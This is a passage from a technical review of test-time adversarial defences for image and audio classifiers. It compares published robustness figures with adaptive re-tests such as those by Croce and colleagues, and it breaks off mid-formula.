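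The formula for DAFAR's detection threshold could mislead anyone who reimplements it. It sets the threshold at the mean score plus two or three times σ/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of training images. With tens of thousands of images, the added term is close to zero, so the detector would reject about half of all ordinary inputs. The reported false alarm rates fit a threshold without the division by n. For normally distributed scores, that threshold would give a rate of 0.13% at three standard deviations above the mean and 2.3% at two.

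The larger problem is that Liu, Yi and colleagues define a white-box attacker but mainly consider one who knows the classifier and is unaware of DAFAR. They argue that attackers rarely get full information about commercial software. That may be true of some products, but the defence remains untested against an adaptive attack. This matters because an adaptive attack defeated MagNet, which also used high reconstruction errors to detect adversarial inputs.

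Writing R(x) for the rebuilt image D(E(x)), an adaptive attacker would

maximise L(f(R(x + d)), y) − c · (detector score of x + d)

over perturbations d within the budget, where f is the classifier, y the correct label, and c sets how much weight goes to avoiding detection. The two goals partly support each other. If the decoder reproduces an attacked image faithfully, the detector finds little to object to, and the classifier receives the perturbation almost intact.

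DAFAR's best protection is that the classifier and the decoder share their feature layers, so an attack on one also disturbs the other. How much this helps depends on the size of the feature space. If the convolutions in the CIFAR-10 model preserve the image size, as they do in many such networks, E produces 8 × 8 × 192 = 12,288 numbers from an image of 3,072 values. That is ample space for features from which the decoder can rebuild a cat while the classifier's last layers classify them as a dog. The attack above would be a straightforward way to test whether an attacker can find such features within the budget.

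## Feedback by optimising each input at test time

Unlike EGC-FL and CNN-F, which follow a learned rule, other feedback defences optimise each input at test time. They use gradient steps to change the image, or the activations inside the classifier, to improve a chosen score. These defences differ mainly in which score they use. In 2022, Croce and colleagues attacked nine of them, and most of the gains their developers had reported disappeared.

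### Running an attack in reverse

PGD raises the classifier's loss for the correct label. A defender who knew that label could undo much of the damage by taking similar gradient steps to lower the loss. Because the label is unknown at prediction time, the defender needs a substitute score, G, that requires no label but tends to rise when an image is perturbed. The defence lowers G by gradient steps and usually limits how far the image may move from the input. The defender sets this limit, called the cleaning budget, separately from the attacker's ε. The loop cannot undo the attack if the budget is too small, but it can do more harm if the budget is large.

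Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, called their version SOAP. Its best score on CIFAR-10 measures how far the classifier disagrees with itself about two views of an image:

G(x) = ‖f(x) − f(a(x))‖²,

where a flips and crops the image, and f returns the classifier's raw score for every class. A photograph of a frog and its mirror image should get nearly the same scores. A perturbation depends on the exact arrangement of the pixels, so flipping the image should weaken it and make the scores disagree. The obvious objection is that the two views can also agree on the wrong class.

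SOAP takes five steps of 4/255 for each of eleven cleaning budgets and keeps the result with the lowest score. Its classifier must be trained on both this consistency task and the usual classification task, so an operator can't simply add SOAP to an existing model. With a ResNet-18 classifier and an attack budget of 8/255, Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% robust accuracy under FGSM and 51.42% under 20 steps of PGD. PGD should have been clearly stronger than FGSM, but it was slightly weaker here and more than four points weaker on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

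Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, used a contrastive loss, which compares views of the input with views of other images as well as with each other. A small added network turns each view into a vector, z. For two views i and j of the same input, the loss is

−log [exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way, τ is a constant, and the sum includes the other images. The loss is low when views of one image resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. The defence takes 40 steps and may move each pixel value by 16/255, twice the attacker's budget. In front of one adversarially trained classifier, it raised accuracy from 60.90% to 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack.

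### Detectors, confidence and hidden layers

*AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) takes its score from a detector, a small network that reads two of the classifier's layers and estimates the probability that an image carries an attack. The loop changes the image to lower that probability. Hwang, Lee and Rhee trained the detector on blends of clean and fully attacked images, with labels blended in the same proportion, because a detector trained only on the two extremes might give no useful direction for images in between.

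The published gains varied widely. AID-Purifier raised robust accuracy from 51.64% to 52.65% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 22.63% to 49.85% on SVHN. With a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training, robust accuracy reached only 1.35%, so AID-Purifier cannot replace adversarial training on that dataset.

Two other defences use only the classifier's own output and need no extra training. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Anti-Adversary layer, which changes the input in two steps to make the classifier more confident in the label it currently prefers. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduces Hedge Defense, which starts from a random image near the input and takes 20 steps to increase the sum of the losses for all classes.

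Closed-loop control works inside the network. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, assumed that the activations of ordinary images at each layer lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. For each layer t they fitted a projection Eₜ onto that surface, using principal component analysis or an autoencoder and only clean images. At prediction time the defence adds an offset uₜ to the activations xₜ, and chooses all the offsets together to minimise the sum over layers of

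‖Eₜ(xₜ + uₜ) − (xₜ + uₜ)‖² + c‖uₜ‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by c, discourages large offsets. Each round runs the network forwards, passes the errors back through the layers and adjusts every offset. Chen and colleagues, using principal components and an ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reported 50% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, 31% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255.

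SODEF, the stable neural ODE defence from the earlier gradient tests, replaces the explicit score with a differential equation. A solver starts from the classifier's features and follows the equation for a fixed time, and the final layers classify the result. By design, the equation has stable equilibria, points that pull nearby features towards them, so small disturbances should die out. This helps only if the attacked features are still near an equilibrium for the right class. If the attack has moved them into a wrong class's region, the equation's stability will keep them there.

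### Attacks that left out the cleaner

Several of these teams did try to attack their own defences. Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both gave the attacker the objective

L(f(x + d), y) − β · G(x + d),

which rewards a wrong label and a good score together. Like the joint attack on AMRM-Pure, it tries to leave the cleaner nothing to correct. In both papers this attack did no better than ordinary PGD. Mao and colleagues conclude that the attacker faces a "lose-lose situation": ignoring the defence lets it work, while accounting for it uses up budget that the attack needs.

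However, an attacker can beat the cleaner without a good score. The loop can run and make large corrections, as long as the image still ends up with the wrong label. The objective above requires a good score, which the attacker doesn't need, and leaves out the cleaning step P, so it never measures whether the cleaned image is misclassified. Hwang and colleagues used a similar combined attack on AID-Purifier, with the same result. According to Croce and colleagues, Chen and colleagues made the related argument that an adaptive attacker would have to drive the control offsets to zero. This is also wrong, because the network can still misclassify an image when the offsets are not zero.

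### Nine defences, each with its own attack

Croce and colleagues used each defence's original code and its trained models where these were available, and chose a white-box attack to suit each defence. They also measured the classifier's robustness without the defence, which the original papers had not always done under an equally strong attack.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. Cost is the running time of a prediction relative to that of the classifier alone.

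| Defence | Published | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Cost | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× | BPDA, averaged over cleaning steps |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× | BPDA and EOT |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× | BPDA |
| Anti-Adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× | Label-only |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× | Transfer, BPDA and EOT |
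| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× | BPDA |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× | Transfer |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× | Exact gradients |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× | Exact gradients and EOT |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues, who could not quite match the published 50% because the paper and code left out some settings. ATLD+ changes an image in one step to make a detector classify it as clean. Its developers had noticed that perturbations computed on its underlying classifier worked less well than those computed on a different model, a typical sign of gradient masking.

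None of the five defences built on a robust classifier improved it. Four appear to have made it slightly worse, although gaps of one or two points are weak evidence. The harm probably arises because the cleaner adds its own change to the attacker's. In the defence of Mao and colleagues, the attacker can move an image by 8/255 and the loop can move it by another 16/255, so it can end up 24/255 from the original. An attacker who understands the loop can influence both changes.

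The contrastive defence's code also took the comparison images from the same batch as the input, so in the tests they were attacked images too. Croce and colleagues wrote a version with separate comparison images that the attacker couldn't change, and it did no better than the bare classifier, even under transfer attacks. They used batches of 50 instead of the original 512, which may have hurt the defence, but their transfer results with the original code closely matched the published ones. An operator who classifies one image at a time probably won't get the published gain.

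### Why more confidence does not move the boundary

The Anti-Adversary layer shows most clearly how a defence can gain nearly 20 points on a benchmark without correcting a single mistake. Take a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, that computes a margin m. It answers "cat" when m is positive and "dog" when m is negative, and its probability for cat is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The layer makes the classifier more confident in its current answer, so it pushes m away from zero. Suppose it does so by 20. For three versions of a cat photograph:

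| Image | Margin before | Margin after | Answer | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 24 | Cat | 0.018 | Practically 0 |
| Weak attack | 0.5 | 20.5 | Cat | 0.47 | 0.000000001 |
| Successful attack | −0.5 | −20.5 | Dog | 0.97 | 20.5 |

The layer doesn't change the predicted class in any row. The boundary between cat and dog stays at m = 0, and in the last row the layer only makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. Without the layer, the loss rises steadily as the attack pushes the margin towards zero, but with it the loss stays practically at zero up to the boundary and then jumps. PGD therefore stalls, as it does on any overconfident classifier. Attacks that query the model for its scores also get almost no change in the scores they receive.

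The real layer can change pixels by more than enough to do this. It takes two steps of 0.15 with no limit on the total change, so a pixel value can move by 0.3, or about 77/255, which is nearly ten times the attacker's budget.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one. The original classifier's robustness is therefore an upper bound for the defended system, although they take it to be a lower bound. Their strongest base classifier had 60.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An attacker can reuse the same perturbations against the defended version, so its robust accuracy cannot be the 79.21% they report. Even the 66.6% in the table is too high, because Croce and colleagues got both versions down to 63.7% with a simple transfer attack.

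Alfarra and colleagues also argue that full access is unrealistic, because commercial services usually reveal only a model's outputs. Against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from those outputs, the layer raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% after 10,000 queries. The layer is therefore a real obstacle to attackers who depend on confidence scores, but accuracy against RayS, which uses only the predicted label, was 66.6% with or without it. An operator could probably get much of the same protection by not publishing the scores, without any extra computation.

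Hedge Defense is less clear-cut. With two classes, the sum of the losses is log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m), which is smallest at m = 0 and rises equally on both sides. Small steps that increase the sum therefore have the same effect as the Anti-Adversary layer. With ten classes, if class k has probability pₖ, the slope of the sum with respect to its raw score is 10pₖ − 1. The loop raises the score of every class with a probability above 10%, so a strong runner-up can overtake the top class. Wu and colleagues expect the correct class to benefit, because adversarial training makes its loss change more slowly around an image.

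Hedge Defense may also gain accuracy because some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, leaving the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance may restore the original label. In the paper's own measurements against FAB, the AutoAttack component that looks for the smallest successful change, random noise alone raised accuracy from 66.70% to 78.82%, and Hedge Defense raised it to 82.28%. Against PGD, which continues after the label changes, noise had almost no effect on accuracy and Hedge Defense added about two points. When an image counted as misclassified if any of nine attacks succeeded, Hedge Defense raised accuracy from 66.15% to 68.61%, much less than the headline improvement from 66.16% to 72.66% under AutoAttack.

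All those perturbations were computed on the undefended classifier. Croce and colleagues computed new ones through a five-step copy of the defence, averaged over four random starts, and tested them on the full 20-step version. On a similar classifier, the remaining gain became a loss of two points.

### How averaged gradients broke SOAP

SOAP moves each pixel by the sign of a gradient, as AMRM-Pure does, so an attacker needs BPDA. The identity version would use only the gradient at the final cleaned image, z₅. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over the images along the way:

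g = (1/5) · Σₜ ∇L(f(zₜ), y), for t = 1 to 5.

Suppose the five gradients for one pixel are +3, +2, +2, +1 and −3. An attacker who uses only the last image's gradient, −3, lowers the pixel, while one who averages the gradients over the whole path gets +1 and raises it.

The average is probably more reliable because SOAP takes a few large steps. A tiny change to the input can flip the sign of a pixel's step, which moves the pixel 4/255 the other way, and it can also change which of the eleven cleaning budgets is chosen. The final image and its gradient may therefore change abruptly from one attack step to the next. Croce and colleagues say they chose the average because it pushes every image on the path towards a wrong label. It then matters less where the loop stops.

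After 1,000 attack steps, robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 83.7% clean accuracy on the same kind of test. The attack uses only an approximate gradient, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. One SOAP prediction takes about 110 forward and backward passes, so 1,000 steps take roughly 110,000 passes for each attacked image. A defence this slow can look robust because few people have enough compute to test it properly.

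### The case for continuing

Croce and colleagues still call the approach promising. Their results rule out the published figures for nine designs, but they don't show that every possible score must fail. ADP raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, a real gain, though it relies on random noise and a generative model as well as optimisation. AID-Purifier also helped on SVHN at 12/255, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 25.0% even under a long attack. However, the SVHN classifier was unusually weak. Standard adversarial training can produce one with more than 40% robust accuracy, and would be a better use of the effort.

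They also suggest that the heavy computation could become an advantage if it forces attackers to use even more. This seems doubtful for most services. An attacker uses the extra computation only on the images that matter to them, while the operator uses it on every prediction, and nearly all of those may be for honest users.

Closed-loop control has the best theoretical support. Split a perturbation into a part within the surface of ordinary data, z∥, and a part at right angles to it, z⊥. Chen and colleagues prove that if every layer is linear and only rotates its input without stretching it, the squared error after t layers is

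α^(2t) · ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖², with α = c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, α is one half. If z⊥ has length 3 and z∥ has length 1, two layers shrink z⊥ to 0.75 and leave z∥ at 1. The total error falls from 3.16 to 1.25. The control therefore removes perturbations that leave the surface, and random noise in a high-dimensional space mostly leaves it.

The formula also implies that an attacker should put the whole budget into z∥, where the control has no effect. How much harder this restriction makes the attack depends on how many dimensions the surface has. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, studied a linear classifier with a randomly placed boundary and data confined to r of d dimensions. On average, the smallest change that flips the label in the full space is at most √(r/d) times the smallest change that does so within the data's own dimensions. For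 CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, and a surface of 192 dimensions, the ratio is a quarter, so an attacker confined to the surface could need a change about four times as large.

Real classifiers don't have random boundaries, and training may well place a boundary close to the data along the surface. The 2022 paper extends the error bound to nonlinear networks, but only for sufficiently small perturbations. The bound also grows with how much the layers stretch their inputs, so it can be too large to be useful in a deep network. The re-test is consistent with this reading, since the control brought an improvement only from 0.0% to 5.6% at a quarter of the usual budget.

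Chen and colleagues reported that placing their defence in front of an adversarially trained network raised accuracy from 40% to 46% under PGD at 8/255. Croce and colleagues tested the defence only with an ordinary network, because no trained robust one was available and training their own would have taken a lot of compute. Given how the other add-ons fared, the six-point gain would probably disappear under an adaptive attack, but nobody seems to have checked.

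### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has moved towards CLIP and similar vision-language models, where test-time correction is attractive because retraining takes a lot of compute. One such method, CLIPure, fell to zero robust accuracy once an attacker kept the gradient of its loop. Other methods leave the image alone and adjust the model's prompts, which are short learned inputs that accompany the image or the caption. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two of these. R-TPT tunes the prompt for each input to lower the entropy (uncertainty) of the prediction, then combines several altered copies of the image, giving more weight to those that seem trustworthy. TAPT tunes prompts for both text and image, and tries to bring attacked inputs closer to the statistics of clean ones.

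Lowering entropy is close to what the Anti-Adversary layer does, and on a single copy it mostly raises the probability of the class already ranked first. Any correction in R-TPT probably comes from the other copies. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of an attack. Wu and colleagues assume that attacked images usually get uncertain predictions, while *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) bases its defence on the observation that they get unusually certain ones. Both can be true of different attacks. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can choose how far past the decision boundary to push an image.

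Some recent defences are still tested weakly. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding when a CLIP defence should intervene, and tests it with perturbations computed on CLIP alone, by an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The paper calls this the field's standard white-box setting and notes that R-TPT and two other defences in its comparison share the assumption. But this is a transfer attack, and SOAP and Hedge Defense passed the same kind of test before they failed.

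*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) makes more careful claims. Its method, SAFER, adapts a model as the model processes a stream of images. The paper claims robustness only to perturbations computed on an independent model. It also tests an attack aimed at SAFER, and describes a fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

*ATAC* (2025) comes closest to a proper test. The defence compares CLIP's internal representation of an image with those of several altered copies, and corrects the image's representation only if the differences point in a consistent direction. The paper tests the defence against two attacks designed with full knowledge of the alterations, the threshold and the size of the correction. One, the Lure attack, makes the differences line up so that the correction switches on, while using EOT to maximise the loss of the whole pipeline.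 This avoids the mistake in the earlier combined attacks, because the attacker tries to exploit the correction rather than avoid triggering it. Because the defence's builders designed the attack themselves, an independent team should repeat it with more steps and several stand-ins for the threshold before anyone relies on the result.

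## Feedback inside diffusion cleaners

DiffPure uses the input image only once, when it adds noise to it. Later designs feed information about the input, or about the partly cleaned image, back into the process. Some pull the result towards the input during denoising, and some use the input to decide how much noise to add. Others replace the reverse process with gradient steps that move the image in directions computed by the diffusion model.

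A formula that Kassis and colleagues quote from earlier work helps to compare these designs. If the diffusion model were perfect, the probability that DiffPure returns a particular image x̂ would be proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−a‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − a))),

where p is the density of ordinary images, x is the noised input scaled back to its original contrast, and a shrinks as the purifier adds more noise. The first factor favours natural-looking images and the second favours images close to the input. A purifier needs the second factor, because without it the result would be a random natural image. But that factor also lets the perturbation through, and stronger noise only weakens it.

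### Guidance towards the input

GDMP's pull towards the input at each denoising step strengthens the second factor. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, apply the same pull to the model's current guess at the clean image:

x̂ ← x̂ − R · ∇D(x̂, input),

where D is a distance, such as the squared difference, and R sets the strength of the pull. For a single pixel with R = 0.25, this moves the guess halfway to the input. Suppose an attacker has raised a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and the denoiser has brought it back to 0.51. The pull moves it to 0.52. If the denoiser has blurred away a cat's whisker, turning 0.80 into 0.60, the pull restores it to 0.70. The rule corrects both differences in the same way, so it preserves real detail and the attack together.

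The effect shows up when GDMP and DiffPure add the same amount of noise. With 100 forward steps on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that GDMP had higher clean accuracy than DiffPure (95.51% against 91.21%) but lower robust accuracy (47.07% against 54.10%). Lee and Kim tried guidance based on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Robust accuracy was 6.88%, 31.56 points lower than for the same defence without guidance. On ImageNet, at an attack budget of 4/255, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured robust accuracy of 0.39% for GDMP and 30.34% for DiffPure in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

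Adding more noise does not close this path. Zhang and colleagues also ran GDMP with 1,000 forward steps, which leaves the noised image with only about 0.6% of its contrast, so almost everything the output shares with the input must come through the guidance. Robust accuracy was 80.27% when the attacker's copy of the purifier also used 1,000 forward steps, and 45.12% when the copy used 100. The 1,000-step copy probably gave the attacker poor gradients because so little of the image survived the noise. Even 45.12% overstated GDMP's robustness, since exact gradients reduced its robust accuracy to about 20% in tests by Kassis and colleagues.

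Zhang and colleagues built their own guided purifier, DiffAP, which draws new noise at every step and applies the pull only at every second step. It kept 82.23% robust accuracy against the attack with the shorter copy. I would not rely on that figure, because the same attack left MimicDiffusion with 59.57%, while under a later attack using exact gradients, a majority vote over MimicDiffusion's cleaned copies was right for only about a quarter of images. The attack with the shorter copy also averaged only five noise draws, and it used 100 forward steps in this comparison, although a separate experiment found that it became stronger with fewer steps, down to 50.

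Contrastive guidance avoids a direct pull towards the input's pixels. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance*, add a term to the score s that steers the denoising:

guided score = s(x) + λ · ∇ℓ(x).

Here ℓ is high when the image resembles its own version from the previous denoising step more than it resembles other images in the batch, and λ sets the strength.

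Bai and colleagues' theoretical argument uses a two-class model in which an image is yμ plus noise, where y is +1 or −1 and μ is the feature that separates the classes. The main part of the guidance is 2⟨x, μ⟩μ, where ⟨x, μ⟩ measures which class the image leans towards. If ⟨x, μ⟩ is 0.5, the guidance pushes the image further towards class +1. If an attack has changed it to −0.5, the guidance pushes the image towards class −1 and makes the mistake worse, much as the Anti-Adversary layer does. The attack in the analysis leaves ⟨x, μ⟩ almost unchanged because it acts at nearly right angles to μ, but a real attacker could choose a different direction. Bai and colleagues report better results than most earlier defences. A re-test should differentiate through the guidance and use clean comparison images, since the published algorithm uses a batch of attacked ones.

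### A noise level for each input

A fixed noise level is too high for most clean images and perhaps too low for some attacked ones. Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI), which Sun and colleagues propose, sets the level from the length of the score. This length tends to grow as an image moves away from ordinary data. In a test on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, it rose steadily with the size of the perturbation. SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels to get a steadier reading, calls its length s, and adds noise for

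t = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ))

steps. Here t* is the usual fixed level, μ is the average of s over 5,000 clean images, τ controls how sharply the level changes, and b allows it to exceed t*. With t* = 100, τ = 20 and b = 0, an image with an average score length gets 50 steps. One that is 40 above the average gets 88, and one that is 40 below gets 12.

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three purifiers and attacked them with PGD and EOT, using gradients from a shortened copy. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

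| Purifier and dataset | Clean, fixed level | Clean, SSNI | Robust, fixed level | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 93.29% | 47.98% | 48.63% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 92.45% | 94.08% | 36.72% | 40.95% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, CIFAR-10 | 90.10% | 93.55% | 56.05% | 56.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 68.23% | 70.25% | 30.34% | 33.66% |
| GDMP, ImageNet | 74.22% | 75.07% | 0.39% | 5.21% |
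| Lee and Kim's purifier, ImageNet | 70.18% | 72.69% | 42.45% | 43.48% |

The gain is mostly in clean accuracy. That is still useful, because lowering DiffPure's fixed noise level also raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. The larger gains in robust accuracy are less certain, because two are on ImageNet, where the attack took only 20 steps, and the other is for GDMP, which needs exact gradients.

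SSNI also gives the attacker a new target, because a perturbation that keeps s low receives less noise and is easier to preserve. An attack could therefore maximise L − c·s, where L is the classifier's loss on the cleaned image and c is a weight. The number of noising steps is rounded to a whole number, so the attacker would need BPDA to approximate the gradient through the rounding.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested SSNI outside image classification. They added it to AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for sound, in front of a system that checks a speaker's identity. SSNI performed slightly worse than a fixed noise level, both with and without an attack, and was about 20 times slower. AudioPure used only one noising step in this test, so SSNI could reduce the noise only a little.

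The attacks in that comparison also ignored the purifier, and such attacks can hide large differences between defenses. Under one of them, AudioPure and plain random noise had almost the same error rate, 3.85% and 3.80%. When the attacker computed gradients through the purifier, AudioPure's error rate rose to 10.40% and plain noise's to 41.60%. The result is therefore weak evidence about SSNI's robustness, though the slowdown matters regardless.

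### Cleaning only suspicious audio

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use the classifier's own response to choose between two strengths of cleaning. Their classifier separates genuine speech from fake speech, and the attacker wants a fake recording to pass as genuine. The defence cleans each recording lightly and computes

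gap = genuineness score before cleaning − score after light cleaning.

If the gap is unusually large for an unattacked recording, the defence cleans the original strongly. Otherwise it passes the original on unchanged. The idea is that light cleaning disturbs an attack much more than it disturbs ordinary speech, whether genuine or fake.

This gate flagged at least 90% of attacked recordings when attackers were unaware of the defence. Kayhan and Yan then ran an adaptive attack on 120 fake recordings, alongside 120 genuine ones. The attack took 20 PGD steps, averaged eight random runs per step, and treated the cleaning as the identity when computing gradients. The table gives equal error rates for two detectors, AASIST and RawGAT-ST. This is the error rate at the point where the system accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, so lower is better.

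| Defence | AASIST, no attack | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, no attack | RawGAT-ST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 64.17% | 0.83% | 23.33% |
| Fixed diffusion cleaning | 2.50% | 26.67% | 4.17% | 14.17% |
| Gated diffusion cleaning | 0.00% | 25.00% | 0.83% | 13.33% |
| Rounding the sound values | 3.33% | 16.67% | 0.83% | 20.00% |

Gating helps most when there is no attack, because most ordinary recordings reach the detector without being cleaned. Under attack, the advantage over fixed cleaning is less than two points, or about two recordings out of 120. Part of that advantage may come from the genuine recordings, since the equal error rate depends on them too. Simple rounding did much better on one of the detectors.

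The adaptive attack worked largely by evading the gate, which flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings. Many of the others had gaps just below the threshold. Kayhan and Yan note that more attack steps or random runs might do more damage. The identity approximation also suits diffusion cleaning poorly. Still, the study supports adapting the strength of cleaning to spare ordinary inputs, and Sun and colleagues found much the same for images.

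### Optimising the image with a diffusion model

DiffPure draws a random image that is both natural-looking and close to the input. Score optimisation starts from the input and climbs towards more probable images, as ADP does, but with a diffusion model supplying the direction. Each step adds noise n of standard deviation σ to the current image, denoises it with the network D, and moves the image part of the way to the result:

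x ← x + η · (D(x + σn) − x).

The step size is η. For an ideal denoiser, the output minus the input equals σ² times the score, so each step follows the score on average. The result stays close to the cleaner's input because the process starts there and stops after a limited number of steps. A designer can also add an explicit penalty for moving away.

Score-Opt and likelihood maximisation both follow this approach, using one noise level per update. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports that likelihood maximisation kept 38.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the PGD variant from AutoAttack. Adding guidance that raises the classifier's confidence increased this to 40.55%. The gain is small, and the guidance signal has the same weakness as the Anti-Adversary layer.

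AAOpt changes what it means to be faithful to the input. It minimises

−log p(x) − λ · log q(x − input),

where q is a second model, trained on the perturbations that attacks produce. The cleaned image should look natural, and its difference from the input should look like an attack. If q is accurate, the method can remove a perturbation without blurring everything else. As with ADBM, the price is having to choose attacks to train on.

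### TARO's two denoisers

*TARO*, by Wesego and Rooshenas, uses two noise levels per update. The same diffusion network denoises a lightly noised copy of the current image, giving the fine estimate u_f, and a heavily noised copy, giving the coarse estimate u_c. The coarse estimate should contain less of the attack, but it also loses detail. TARO combines them into a target,

u_c + g(u_f − u_c),

and takes a gradient step that reduces the squared distance between the image and this target. It then repeats the process with less noise, for 20 steps in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. A version called TARO-3 adds a middle noise level.

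Suppose a pixel should be 0.60, but both denoisers smooth it too much, giving u_c = 0.50 and u_f = 0.58. With g = 1, the target is the fine estimate, 0.58. With g = 1.25, the target is 0.60, because the formula extends the trend from coarse to fine. With g = 3, it overshoots to 0.74. The same extrapolation amplifies any part of the attack that only the fine denoiser lets through. If the attack raises u_f by 0.02 and leaves u_c unchanged, the target rises by 0.02g.

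The paper varies g on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The second column below applies each setting to the example pixel. The last column adds a consistency penalty for differences between the two estimates.

| g | Target in the example | Clean accuracy | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, Euclidean 0.5 | Euclidean 0.5, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 57.48% | 75.51% |
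| 0.75 | 0.56 | 85.73% | 79.55% | 61.00% | 79.42% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 63.40% | 85.28% |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 69.33% | 89.05% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 92.96% | 79.68% | 72.91% | 86.39% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 66.27% | 74.86% |

Without the penalty, the coarse estimate drops out of the formula at g = 1, and the fine denoiser alone already gives 85.93% robust accuracy at 8/255. Extrapolating with g = 1.5 adds 1.1 points of robust accuracy, which is less than the variation between runs, and 1.6 points of clean accuracy. Giving the coarse estimate more weight, with g below 1, lowers both. The second noise level therefore explains very little of TARO's apparent 23-point lead over Score-Opt at this budget. It seems to help more under the Euclidean budget, where robust accuracy rises by almost ten points between g = 1 and g = 2.

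### How the result depends on the attack

The attack behind this table used 20 PGD steps and the one-step gradient approximation. The next table sets such results beside those of the full-loop AutoAttack test on 128 images. TARO-2 is the version with two noise levels, and TARO-2-AA adds AAOpt's model of perturbations:

| Defence | PGD, one-step gradient | AutoAttack, full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt | 64.96% | 74.22% |
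| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO-2 drops by 17 points and ends up slightly below Score-Opt. With 128 images the standard error is about four points, so the order of those two is uncertain, but the earlier gap between them has gone. TARO-2-AA beats AAOpt by only two points, well within the error, so most of TARO-2-AA's robustness in this test seems to come from the learned model of perturbations. That advantage may not carry over to other images, because on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, adding the perturbation model lowered TARO-2's robust accuracy under PGD from 72.3% to 67.3%.

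The full-loop attack was weaker than PGD against Score-Opt, whose accuracy was nine points higher under it. Some of that gap may come from different test settings, but the full-loop attack could also miss many adversarial examples on TARO-2-AA, so the 87.50%, which comes from a small test, is an upper bound.

The PGD results already gave reason to doubt TARO-2's robust accuracy of 88.27% at 8/255. Its accuracy was only 69.21% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, while DiffPure and Score-Opt both did better under the Euclidean budget. The paper suggests that Euclidean perturbations are harder for TARO because they are smoother or more widely spread. But a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by only about 2.3 levels, well within the 8 that the other budget allows. If the paper's explanation is right, an attacker limited to 8/255 could use many of the same perturbations,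 so the 88.27% figure was too high.

### Checks by the developers and tests still needed

TARO treats its target as a constant when it computes each update (a stop-gradient). Wesego and Rooshenas removed the stop-gradient to check whether it was hiding useful gradients. Robust accuracy fell slightly, from 88.27% to 86.51% for TARO-2 and from 86.91% to 85.86% for TARO-2-AA. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test again used the one-step attack. Removing the stop-gradient also changes how the defence cleans, so the test compared two different defences.

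A better test would leave the defence alone and change only the attacker's backward pass. With plain gradient steps of size η, one update is

x ← x − 2η(x − T(x)),

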